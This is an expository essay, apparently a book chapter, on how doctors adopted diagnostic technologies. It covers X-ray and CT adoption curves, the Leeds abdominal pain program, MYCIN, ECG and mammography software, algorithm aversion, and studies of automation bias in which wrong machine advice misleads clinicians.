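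### Fitting a curve to the fracture figures

Adoption often follows an S-shape, with slow growth at first, then a rapid rise, then a levelling off as few non-users remain. The logistic curve is the simplest mathematical version. Let p be the share of eligible cases in which doctors use the technology. The odds of use are p/(1 − p), so a share of 50% means odds of 1, and a share of 80% means odds of 4. A logistic curve assumes that the odds grow by the same percentage every year. Their natural logarithm, the log-odds, then rises in a straight line:

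ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt

Here t is time in years, a is the log-odds at the starting date and b is the slope. The share grows at a rate of b × p × (1 − p) per year, which is fastest when p is 50%. One common explanation is that users persuade non-users, which happens most often when there are many of both.

Howell's first two fracture figures are enough to fix the curve. In 1900 the odds were 2/21, or 0.095, and the log-odds were −2.35. In 1909 the odds were 1 and the log-odds were 0. The log-odds therefore rose by 2.35 in nine years, a slope of about 0.26 per year, which means that the odds grew by about 30% annually. Counting years from 1909 makes a equal to zero, and the equation becomes:

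p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.26t))

The curve predicts about 95% for 1920 (t = 11) and about 98.5% for 1925 (t = 16). Howell found 100% and 85.7%. The 1920 prediction amounts to 13 patients out of 14, one fewer than Howell found. The 1925 prediction is slightly above the top of the confidence interval. Perhaps the true ceiling was below 100%, because some patients had minor fractures or were too ill to move.

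The good result for 1920 proves very little. A logistic curve with two adjustable numbers will pass exactly through any two points like these, so only the later years test it, and only weakly, because many other curves also end up near 100%. Even a straight line through the first two figures reaches 100.5% in 1920. The prediction is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If doctors had X-rayed four of the 23 fracture patients in 1900 instead of two, the curve would have predicted 87% for 1920.

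The same method fails badly when applied to all patients. A logistic curve through the 1900 and 1909 figures predicts that 38% of patients would have an X-ray in 1920 and 62% in 1925, but the real figures were 17% and 25%. The curve overshoots because it assumes that every patient would eventually have an X-ray. A forecaster needs to know how many cases are eligible, which early adoption figures do not show. The curve also cannot identify a cause. It passes smoothly through 1912, when Bowen arrived, and does not show whether doctors used the pictures.

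### CT scans in emergency departments

Computed tomography (CT), which combines X-rays from many angles into cross-sectional images of the body, has much better adoption data than the early X-ray. Larson, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *National Trends in CT Utilization in the Emergency Department, 1995-2007*, used a US survey that sampled about 30,000 emergency visits a year. The share of visits with a CT scan rose from 2.8% in 1995 to 13.9% in 2007, or by 14.2% a year. An exponential curve fitted the data better than a logistic one, which would level off, and the researchers saw no sign of a slowdown. Fierce Healthcare's *CT exam use in ERs rises six-fold* reported that if the trend continued, one emergency visit in five would include a CT scan by 2011.

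After 2007, growth in the share of visits with a CT scan slowed to an average of about 3.5% a year. The share reached 23.4% in 2022, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey*, the same survey that Larson and colleagues had used. Extending the exponential curve to 2022 gives 102%, and a logistic curve through the 1995 and 2007 figures gives 58%. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so even twelve years of good data did not show when growth would slow.

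Some other measures have climbed faster. Applied Radiology's *CT Imaging Use in U.S. Emergency Departments Nearly Doubles* (2025) reports that CT scans per 100 emergency encounters among Medicare patients rose from 28.7 in 2013 to 67.1 in 2023 (about 9% a year). This measure counts scans rather than visits, so one patient's scans of several body parts can each count, and most Medicare patients are over 65. Hall's *Study Shows 45 Percent Increase in Emergency Department Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that CT scans of the head and neck per 1,000 encounters rose by 76.9% between 2016 and 2025 (about 6.5% a year), while scans of the head without contrast dye rose by only 33% (about 3% a year).

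CT did not clearly spread faster than the X-ray had. Its use rose from 2.8% to 23.4% of emergency visits in the 27 years from 1995, while X-ray use at the Pennsylvania Hospital rose from 1.31% to 25.25% of patients in 25 years. The two groups of patients differ too much for a close comparison, and CT was already more than twenty years old in 1995.

More scanning is not necessarily overuse. A common warning sign of overuse is a falling yield, the share of scans that find what the doctor was looking for. *Computed Tomographic Angiography and Yield for Gastrointestinal Bleeding in the Emergency Department* (2025) followed one large hospital's use of a type of CT that can show bleeding in the gut. The number of these scans rose from 30 in 2017 to 288 in 2023, while the share that found bleeding fell from 20% to 6.3%. But the number of scans that found bleeding rose from 6 to 18, so the 258 extra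 scans came with 12 extra findings, or about one in 21. Whether the extra scans were worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed bleed would have done, and on their cost, the radiation and the time they took from other patients.

Diagnostic yield can rise even as doctors scan a larger share of patients. *Trends in CT Utilization and Diagnostic Yield for Abdominal Pain* (2026) found that the share of adults with abdominal pain who had a CT scan in US emergency departments rose from 38.1% in 2016 to 48.4% in 2022. The share of scans that led to a diagnosis of a condition needing emergency care also rose modestly, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, which suggests that the extra scans for abdominal pain were not simply wasteful.

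Doctors believe that they order too many scans. *Emergency physician perceptions of medically unnecessary advanced diagnostic imaging* (Kanzaria, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 435 US emergency physicians, including trainees, about CT and MRI (which uses magnetic fields). In the survey, 97% said that at least some of the scans they ordered were medically unnecessary, and the average estimate was 22%. They mainly blamed fear of missing an unlikely diagnosis and fear of being sued. These are opinions from a hand-picked sample, not a review of cases, so the 22% is only a rough guide. A doctor who orders a scan while thinking it unnecessary has largely made the decision already, like the Philadelphia doctors who X-rayed a leg 18 days after admission, and so is not trusting the machine too much.

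## Why doctors rejected early diagnostic programs but accepted computer readings of ECGs and mammograms

Doctors make the diagnosis when they read an X-ray or a CT scan, but from the late 1950s researchers also wrote programs that suggested diagnoses. Doctors accepted some of these programs much more readily than others. In Leeds, a program for abdominal pain outperformed senior surgeons in its first published trial, yet few hospitals went on using it. ECG software makes well-known mistakes but produces more than 100 million readings a year in the United States. American radiologists took no more than a decade to adopt software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays), and large studies then found that it had little or no benefit for patients.

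### How the Leeds program calculated

Around 1970, Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. This is a hard diagnosis for a junior doctor at night. The pain may be appendicitis, which needs an operation, or it may pass without anyone finding a cause, as it did in about half of the Leeds patients. The program considered seven possibilities: appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, a blocked small bowel, pancreatitis, a perforated ulcer, inflamed pouches in the bowel wall, and "non-specific" pain with no apparent cause.

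The doctor filled in a form about the patient's history and examination, and an assistant typed in the answers. The program then applied Bayes' rule, which revises a probability given new evidence. This required figures for how common each disease is among such patients and how often each finding occurs in people with that disease. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (Hasman, 1999) reports that the team took these figures from real patients. The program did significantly worse when the team used doctors' estimates instead.

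*Test reduction* (Spicer, 1980) illustrates the arithmetic with figures from Northwick Park Hospital in London on a simpler question: whether a patient with abdominal pain needs to be admitted. One example is a patient whose pain is moderate and getting better, but whose abdominal muscles tense when the doctor presses on them, a sign called guarding.

| Finding | Patients needing admission | Patients not needing it | Ratio |
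|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate pain | 66.1% | 90.4% | 0.73 |
| Pain getting better | 60.5% | 82.7% | 0.73 |
| Guarding | 78.9% | 12.5% | 6.31 |

About 60% of the patients needed admission, so the odds before the examination are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each finding multiplies the odds by its ratio. The moderate, improving pain lowers them to 0.8, and the guarding then raises them to about 5:

1.5 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 6.31 ≈ 5

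Odds of 5 to 1 mean a probability of about 83%, so the patient should probably stay. The Leeds program did the same calculation for seven diseases instead of two groups. For each disease, it multiplied the disease's frequency by how often each finding on the form occurred in patients with that disease. It then divided each product by the total of all seven, so that the probabilities added up to 100%, and printed the results.

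Multiplying the ratios is a shortcut that assumes the findings are independent of each other within each group. The alternative is to count how many past patients had exactly the same combination of findings. This is possible for three findings, and gives 87% instead of 83%. But Spicer calculates that the items on de Dombal's form could combine in about 10^17 ways, far more than the 4 × 10^9 people then alive. The shortcut can be badly wrong when findings overlap. Some doctors do not distinguish guarding from rigidity of the abdomen, and if a program counted both, with the same ratio for each, the patient's odds would jump from 5 to 32, or 97%, although the doctor had learned nothing new. Spicer reports that the method still gave useful results, mainly because a program only has to rank the diseases correctly.

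The probability also depends on how many such patients need admission in the first place. At a hospital where only 10% did, the same three findings would give a probability of 27%. A program that still used the Northwick Park figures would print 83% there, and the doctor couldn't tell from the printout that it was wrong. Hasman describes this as a real obstacle when the Leeds program moved to other hospitals. Local referral habits changed how common each disease was, and doctors in different places also meant different things by the same terms.

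### The trials of 1972 and 1986

De Dombal's team published its first comparison of the program with doctors in 1972. Over eleven months, the team had run the program on 304 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds, using the findings that a doctor in specialist training had recorded on first seeing each one. The program ranked the right diagnosis first for 279 patients (91.8%), while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right about 242 (79.6%). The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors identified 75. Following the program's diagnoses would have led to six needless operations for suspected appendicitis, compared with the more than twenty that the surgeons performed.

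The comparison disadvantaged the program in one way, because senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. But the team withheld the program's output from the treating doctors, so the trial could not show whether it helped anyone make a diagnosis. The trial also took place where the program's makers worked and had spent years agreeing on what each term meant.

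*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) tested the program as an aid in eight hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. It compared the periods before and after the computers arrived. The share of patients whom the first doctor diagnosed correctly rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before the operation fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Mortality fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

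Some of the improvement in diagnosis was less impressive than it looks, because it came from doctors leaving fewer diagnoses blank, which is easier than correcting wrong ones. The first doctor recorded no diagnosis in 14% of cases before the computers were introduced and 2% afterwards, and the researchers counted each blank as an error. Firm but wrong diagnoses also became rarer.

In four of the hospitals, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package. Doctors who used only the paper form improved from 45.7% to 56.7%, and those who used both the form and the computer reached 64.8%. When doctors also received regular feedback on their own results, every hospital averaged at least 68%. The form alone therefore accounted for 11 of the 19 points gained with the form and computer together. It made doctors ask every patient the relevant questions.

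The computer had become much less accurate than in the first trial. Its most probable diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases where doctors or assistants ran it and the final diagnosis was known, down from 91.8%. Doctors had skipped it in some cases they thought obvious, and including these raised the figure only to just over 70%.

### The Scottish test

Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the abdominal pain program and an amended version on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. The original was right in 48% to 59% of cases and the amended version in 56% to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

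The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because a program that is less accurate than the doctor overall can still help if it catches cases the doctor would miss and the doctor can tell when to trust it. But the result does show how much the program's early success had depended on the Leeds setting. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, found this pattern across 32 studies. The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity into one number, was about three times as high when developers evaluated their own tool as when outsiders did, and about eight times as high when the tool was tested where it had been developed as when it was tested elsewhere.

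Sutton's review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, from the same year, described the method as "little used" and credited the better care in earlier trials to structured forms and feedback, not to the computer. Adams and colleagues' figures support most of this, but about 8 points of accuracy appeared only when doctors also had the computer, and a statistical analysis found that both the form and the computer contributed. The computer may still have worked partly by making doctors take more care. Adams and colleagues thought that a major effect of the package was to motivate inexperienced doctors to do the job properly. The Leeds doctors' accuracy fell back when an early trial of the system ended, which would fit with this explanation.

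The best evidence on the dispute is a randomised trial of 5,193 patients, included in Liu and colleagues' review. Doctors with some form of decision support admitted 34.2% to 38.5% of their patients, while doctors without it admitted 42.8%. The trial found no difference in burst appendices or needless operations, though reducing these had seemed to be the main benefit in 1986. Liu and colleagues also estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer program, although that depends on their assumptions. A hospital that kept the form and gave up the computer was therefore making a defensible choice, and its doctors shouldn't be counted among professionals who resisted a better machine.

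### Five minutes per patient

Most of the doctors who gave up the Leeds program had not read Sutton, and some stopped before the Scottish results came out. Seven health districts in the north-west of England introduced the program on trial in 1987, but a year later only two still used it for routine care. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, interviewed the people in charge and found three main causes: senior doctors did not support the program, junior doctors disliked it, and there were too few clerical staff to run it.

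The junior doctors had a practical reason for disliking the program. Hasman puts the time for one computer diagnosis at five minutes, so a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients a day would need 75 to 100 minutes to use it for all of them. In Adams and colleagues' study, research assistants did about 40% of the computer entries, and hospitals without such help would have had to find the time elsewhere.

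Few of the doctors who had tried the system were openly hostile to it. Adams and colleagues surveyed 100 users, and 76 replied. About 30% of the respondents said the system took too long when they were busy, but only four disapproved of it on principle, and 94.3% thought it should be more widely available. Those who replied may have been keener on it than those who didn't. Even doctors who sincerely wanted their hospital to have the system might not use it on a busy night.

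Confidence also discourages doctors from consulting a diagnostic program. Hasman describes a study in an emergency department where junior doctors were on average more than 90% sure of their diagnosis and treatment plan before they consulted a computer system, but their diagnoses were right in less than 60% of cases. A doctor who is 90% sure has little reason to spend five minutes on a second opinion, so a program that runs only on request will mostly miss the errors that the doctor does not suspect.

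### MYCIN and INTERNIST-I

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used hundreds of if-then rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 test, eight specialists judged treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing who had written them. They found 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for individual members of the Stanford faculty. Yet doctors never used MYCIN to treat patients. They would have had to sit at a terminal and answer a long list of questions, many of which the hospital's laboratory had already answered on paper. No one had settled whether the doctor, the hospital or the programmers would be liable if a patient died after bad advice.

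INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, was more ambitious. Its developers wanted it to cover all of general internal medicine, including patients with several diseases at once (Miller, Pople and Myers, *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant*, 1982). The program compared a patient's findings with stored profiles of hundreds of diseases. On 19 difficult published cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses, it found 25, the treating doctors found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases found 35. Entering one case could take an hour or more. Miller later criticised what he called the program's "Greek Oracle" model, in which the doctor handed over all the facts and waited passively for an answer.

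Doctors also had good reason to doubt the reliability of such programs. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, found that few if any programs were acting as consultants to physicians. In rule-based programs such as MYCIN, a new rule could interfere with the old ones in ways its author had not foreseen. Programs that matched profiles, such as INTERNIST-I, did badly with diseases that changed over time or looked different because of earlier treatment, and they could not explain how they reached their conclusions. Schwartz and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect doctors to rely on a program without such an explanation. They also pointed out that rule-based programs had done well in industry, but that an undetected fault in a telephone network is easier to tolerate than a wrong diagnosis in a seriously ill patient.

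These criticisms are hard to reconcile with doctors' acceptance of computer ECG readings, because the software gave very little explanation for its results and made mistakes with seriously ill patients.

### Do people dislike advice from machines?

Psychologists have suggested that people in general reject such programs because they seem to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), people bet money on forecasts by a statistical model or a human, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it than people who had not, even though it usually beat the human.

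A doctor may also worry about what patients will think. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, asked students, patients in a waiting room and medical students to read about a doctor who either used a computer aid or did not. All three groups rated the doctor's diagnostic ability highest when the doctor used no aid. In a later experiment by members of the same team, people marked doctors down for consulting a computer but not for consulting a colleague. The participants judged doctors in written scenarios, and a patient who knows and likes a doctor might react differently.

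Other researchers have not found this aversion, or have found the opposite. Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing*, let people choose between a human fund manager and an algorithm. The participants cared about returns and lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the manager after errors. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that ordinary people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. If doctors are like these professionals, aversion may still help explain why they neglected the Leeds program.

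But it cannot explain much on its own, because the same profession accepted ECG software. One likely reason is that most of these experiments make people choose between a machine and a human. A doctor who picks up an ECG with a reading already printed on it does not have to choose, and can cross the reading out. Dietvorst and colleagues found in later experiments that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Patients also usually do not know that a computer was involved in reading their ECG.

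### How the reading came to be printed on the ECG

Computer reading of ECGs did not catch on quickly either. *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a history co-written by Peter Macfarlane, who worked on the technique in Glasgow for decades, dates the first attempt to 1957, when Hubert Pipberger began work at a veterans' hospital in Washington. His program attached a probability to each possible diagnosis, rather like de Dombal's. Cesar Caceres, who started in 1959, also in Washington, instead programmed the computer to apply the criteria doctors already used.

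Early computer ECG systems needed a lot of equipment. In about 1971 Glasgow Royal Infirmary introduced what its makers believed was the first routine system to run on a hospital's own minicomputer. Staff wheeled a recorder to the patient on a trolley and brought the tape back to the laboratory. One technician ran the tape and listened to the patient's details, while another watched the signal on a screen and started converting it to digital form. The analysis took about a minute. The process was clumsy, but it added no work for the doctor, who needed an ECG anyway. The computer took its data directly from the electrical signal, whereas the Leeds program depended on a doctor to turn an examination into ticks on a form.

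Microprocessors then made it possible to build the computer into the recording machine, and by the early 1980s manufacturers were selling ECG software for this, including the Glasgow program. *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians* (Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues, 1989) reports that computers processed an estimated 15% of the roughly 100 million ECGs that Americans had in 1983, or about 15 million, 26 years after Pipberger began. *The Computerized ECG* (Smulyan, 2018) reports that computer readings had passed 100 million a year by 2018. Most machines now sold can print an interpretation. Few counts exist for the years between, so it is hard to say when growth was fastest, but the increase came after the software had moved from the laboratory to the bedside.

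Grauer and colleagues also studied what doctors gained from computer readings. Two primary care physicians and two ECG experts read 115 ECGs, collected at a community hospital in Florida in early 1984, first without the computer's interpretation and then with it. The primary care physicians changed 45% of their readings, usually in one detail, and 90% of their changes brought them closer to the computer's interpretation. Half of the changes also brought them closer to the experts' readings, while 17% took them further away. The experts changed 39% of their readings. With only four readers the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the printout was a useful second opinion for doctors without a cardiologist at hand.

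The same experiment shows why errors by the software did less damage to its reputation than one might expect. The two experts agreed completely on only 22% of the tracings, and they disagreed on a third of the ECGs that at least one reader had called normal. When specialists differ this much, a doctor who dislikes a computer reading can treat it as one more opinion instead of as proof that the machine doesn't work. The software still made serious mistakes. It gave no strong indication of a recent heart attack in three of the eight patients who had signs of a probable or definite one.

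In 1991, a European project ran a larger comparison, testing several ECG programs on 1,220 patients whose condition doctors had established by other means. The programs classified a median of 69.7% of cases correctly and eight cardiologists 76.3%, though the best programs came close to the best cardiologists. The gap of nearly 7 points was similar to the one in Scotland, where the better abdominal pain program had trailed the doctors by between 3 and 9 points. Accuracy relative to doctors therefore cannot explain why hospitals bought thousands of copies of ECG software but gave up the abdominal pain programs.

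Part of the explanation is that average accuracy doesn't show where the software is useful to doctors. Smulyan credits it with reading most normal ECGs correctly and saving physicians time. A great many ECGs are normal, so a doctor often gets a correct draft and only has to sign it. The errors cluster in abnormal rhythms, pacemakers and heart attacks, so Smulyan wants a trained physician to check the computer's reading of every tracing. But a doctor who has just signed fifty correct drafts may not read the next one as carefully.

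### Mammograms and Medicare

In the American studies below, radiologists found about four cancers in every 1,000 screening mammograms. Tired readers overlook some cancers, and computer-aided detection (CAD) is meant to prevent this. *Human Factors in Computer-aided Mammography* (Hartswood, 1999) describes how CAD systems analyse a digitised mammogram and prompt the reader to look at places that might be cancer. The radiologist should first read the image without the marks, then display them and check each one.

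The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial system in 1998, and Medicare began to pay an extra fee for its use in 2001. In a 2001 study of 12,860 mammograms in Texas, radiologists recorded their opinion before they looked at the computer's marks. They found 41 cancers on their own, and the marks led them to eight more. But the study's design could hardly have shown any harm to detection, because the cancers from the first reading already counted. It could not show whether radiologists in a busy clinic would look less carefully because they expected the marks.

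By then the software was spreading fast. Fenton and colleagues found in Medicare records that the share of screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006. In 2008 it was 74%, according to another analysis of Medicare data. CAD spread faster than X-rays had at the Pennsylvania Hospital. The odds that a radiologist used CAD more than doubled every year between 2001 and 2006, while the odds that the hospital X-rayed a broken bone grew by about 30% a year after 1900.

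In the middle of this rise, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) published the first large study of ordinary practice, *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*. They examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so false alarms rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 healthy women. The biopsy rate rose by almost 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after).

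*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists in 66 clinics from 2003 to 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 mammograms and not for 129,807. This study addressed most of the objections that defenders of CAD could raise to the earlier evidence, which were that seven clinics were too few, that the radiologists were still learning and that the software had to work from scanned film.

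| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The extra false alarms had disappeared, but CAD still showed no benefit. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with it. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so differences between the clinics or the women may have affected the results, but they are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit in both studies. Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD to American health care at more than $400 million a year.

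British screening clinics were interested for a different reason, because two specialists usually read each mammogram and a computer might replace one of them. Cancer Research UK's *Computers could assist doctors in screening for breast cancer* (2006) reported a study in which one expert with CAD was as accurate as two experts, and suggested that the software could almost halve radiologists' workload. A trial with about 31,000 women supported this two years later. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198, although the single reader called back slightly more healthy women (3.9% of all those screened, compared with 3.4%). The National Health Service still kept its second human reader.

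### What the accepted machines had in common

The British decision is some of the best evidence that payment matters. Britain had arguably stronger evidence for CAD than the United States did, but its clinics earned no additional fee for each mammogram that a computer marked. American clinics did, and could recover the price of the equipment by using it often. The comparison is imperfect because the British already had two readers, so they had less accuracy to gain, and the extra recalls were another drawback. Payment also can't have been essential to adoption, since ECG software helped busy doctors read faster whatever Medicare paid.

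The rejected and accepted programs differ more consistently in how much work they required of doctors. The Leeds program, MYCIN and INTERNIST-I all needed someone to enter what the doctor had seen and heard, while ECG and mammography software took its data from an existing signal or image. The Leeds program did reasonably well when other people entered the data. In Adams and colleagues' study, which paid for assistants in some hospitals, doctors got a computer diagnosis in about three quarters of the cases where researchers had encouraged them to seek one. Across the six emergency department studies that Liu and colleagues found, use ranged from 10% to 77%.

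An ECG machine with the software switched on also prints its reading whether or not the doctor is in doubt, so even an overconfident junior doctor who would never have asked for a reading gets one. The effect of this default is hard to separate from that of the saving in work, since the two nearly always came together. CAD is a partial exception, because radiologists were supposed to call up its marks only after reading the mammogram themselves, yet it still spread quickly.

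A program's accuracy was a poor guide to whether doctors would accept it. Accuracy mattered somewhat, since a program that misread normal ECGs would have saved nobody any time. But British hospitals were already using the Leeds program less before Sutton published the Scottish results, and American radiologists kept using CAD after Fenton and colleagues published theirs. In both cases doctors decided without waiting for a good independent test, and the hospitals and insurers that paid for the machines did not make them wait.

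## How wrong machine advice leads to wrong diagnoses

American radiologists found about as many cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) as without it, but that average can hide two opposite effects. CAD can lead radiologists to cancers they would have missed by marking them on the mammogram. When it leaves a cancer unmarked, though, they may pass over one they would have found on their own. Experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong advice can separate these effects.

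Psychologists first described automation bias in studies of aviation. It can cause a doctor to look for too little evidence or to misjudge the evidence she has.

Suppose a man has chest pain from a strained muscle, and the ECG machine prints "acute ischaemia", meaning that part of the heart is short of blood. The doctor reads this before she has formed a view, which narrows her search, and she doesn't ask whether the pain gets worse when he moves his arm. She then interprets a harmless bump in the tracing as ischaemia because she is fitting the evidence to the printout. She follows the wrong advice and sends him for a procedure on his arteries, which is a commission error. If the machine had failed to flag a real heart attack, the same narrowed search could have led her to miss it, which would be an omission error.

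### Looking in fewer places

The legal article *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a 2004 study of omission errors in mammography by Alberdi and colleagues. Many readers failed to act on abnormalities that the computer had not marked. When a mammogram was ambiguous, readers also took the lack of a mark as reassurance that they did not need to call the woman back.

In 2013 Povyakalo and colleagues analysed how 50 readers had judged 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six most skilled found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. CAD mostly marked cancers that were easy to see, so the best readers had little to gain from its marks and could miss difficult cancers if they trusted it when it marked nothing. Six readers are too few for a precise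 estimate, but the result shows how a tool can make little difference on average and still make the best doctors' judgments worse.

A machine's advice can also change which evidence a doctor collects. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

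| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Useful drug: effectiveness rating (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 patients with the "low" label. About nine of those 13 would have recovered with the drug, compared with about three without it. The labels also made the mistake harder to discover, because a physician who treated 27 of the 30 "high" patients had only three untreated ones to compare them with.

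But a shortage of evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, the average physician left 19 of the "low" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover. This strongly suggested that the drug did nothing, yet physicians still rated it 47 out of 100 for such patients.

The ratings for "high" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that percentage without subtracting the patients who would have recovered without treatment. People make this mistake even without machine advice. But it does not explain why the ratings were about 20 points lower for patients who had a different label and recovered just as often.

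### Seeing the evidence and misjudging it

Some people accept a machine's wrong advice even after looking at the evidence against it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* calls this "looking-but-not-seeing" and notes that participants in several experiments made errors even though they had opened enough information to catch the mistake.

In an early experiment in 2003, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti measured how often a printed computer interpretation of an ECG misleads doctors. They asked 30 trainee doctors to read ten ECGs, half of them with the computer's interpretation. When the computer was wrong, the trainees made the same mistake 67.7% of the time if they could see its interpretation and 34.6% of the time if they couldn't. Blaming the computer for every shared mistake would therefore be wrong about half the time, because the trainees would have made those mistakes anyway.

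*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) found that doctors read ECGs more accurately when given a single correct suggestion and much less accurately when given a single incorrect one. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so asking how sure they felt would not have exposed many of the errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, in which wrong suggestions had a larger effect. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

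| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from correct ones. The radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion, but it's hard to believe that inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated only a fifth of them correctly.

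Experience protected radiologists here, but in Povyakalo and colleagues' analysis the best readers lost the most. This may be because an experienced radiologist can recognise a wrong rating but has nothing to disagree with when a mark is missing. Medical training also seems to help against persuasive wrong answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its conclusions about skin disease in plain language. The tool's wrong answers had much less influence on people with more clinical training, but still had some.

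Advice can also shift a judgement without replacing it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and they often measure it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. On a measure closely related to the weight of advice, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, they averaged 0.51, so they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate.

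The laboratory needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist correctly estimates 20% but then moves halfway towards the AI's figure of 40%, the estimate becomes 30%. The laboratory may then run the test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation that should have guided the patient's treatment.

Moving halfway towards the AI's estimate can be reasonable. Averaging two independent estimates often improves on both, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats a weight of about 50% as generally rational. But the pathologists also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, although less far. When they had only ten seconds per image, the average weight they gave the AI's estimates rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

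### The same reading but a different treatment

Most of these experiments examine only the diagnosis. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, also asked what doctors would do next. At teaching conferences, 105 trainee doctors each took a handout from a concealed stack. Every handout contained the same short case and ECG, but some also included a computer interpretation that wrongly reported acute ischaemia.

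The wrong interpretation did not significantly change how the trainees read the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, compared with 10% of those who did not. Revascularization is a procedure to restore blood flow through or around a blocked artery. Even among trainees who had themselves read the ECG as showing ischaemia, the figures were 54% and 25%.

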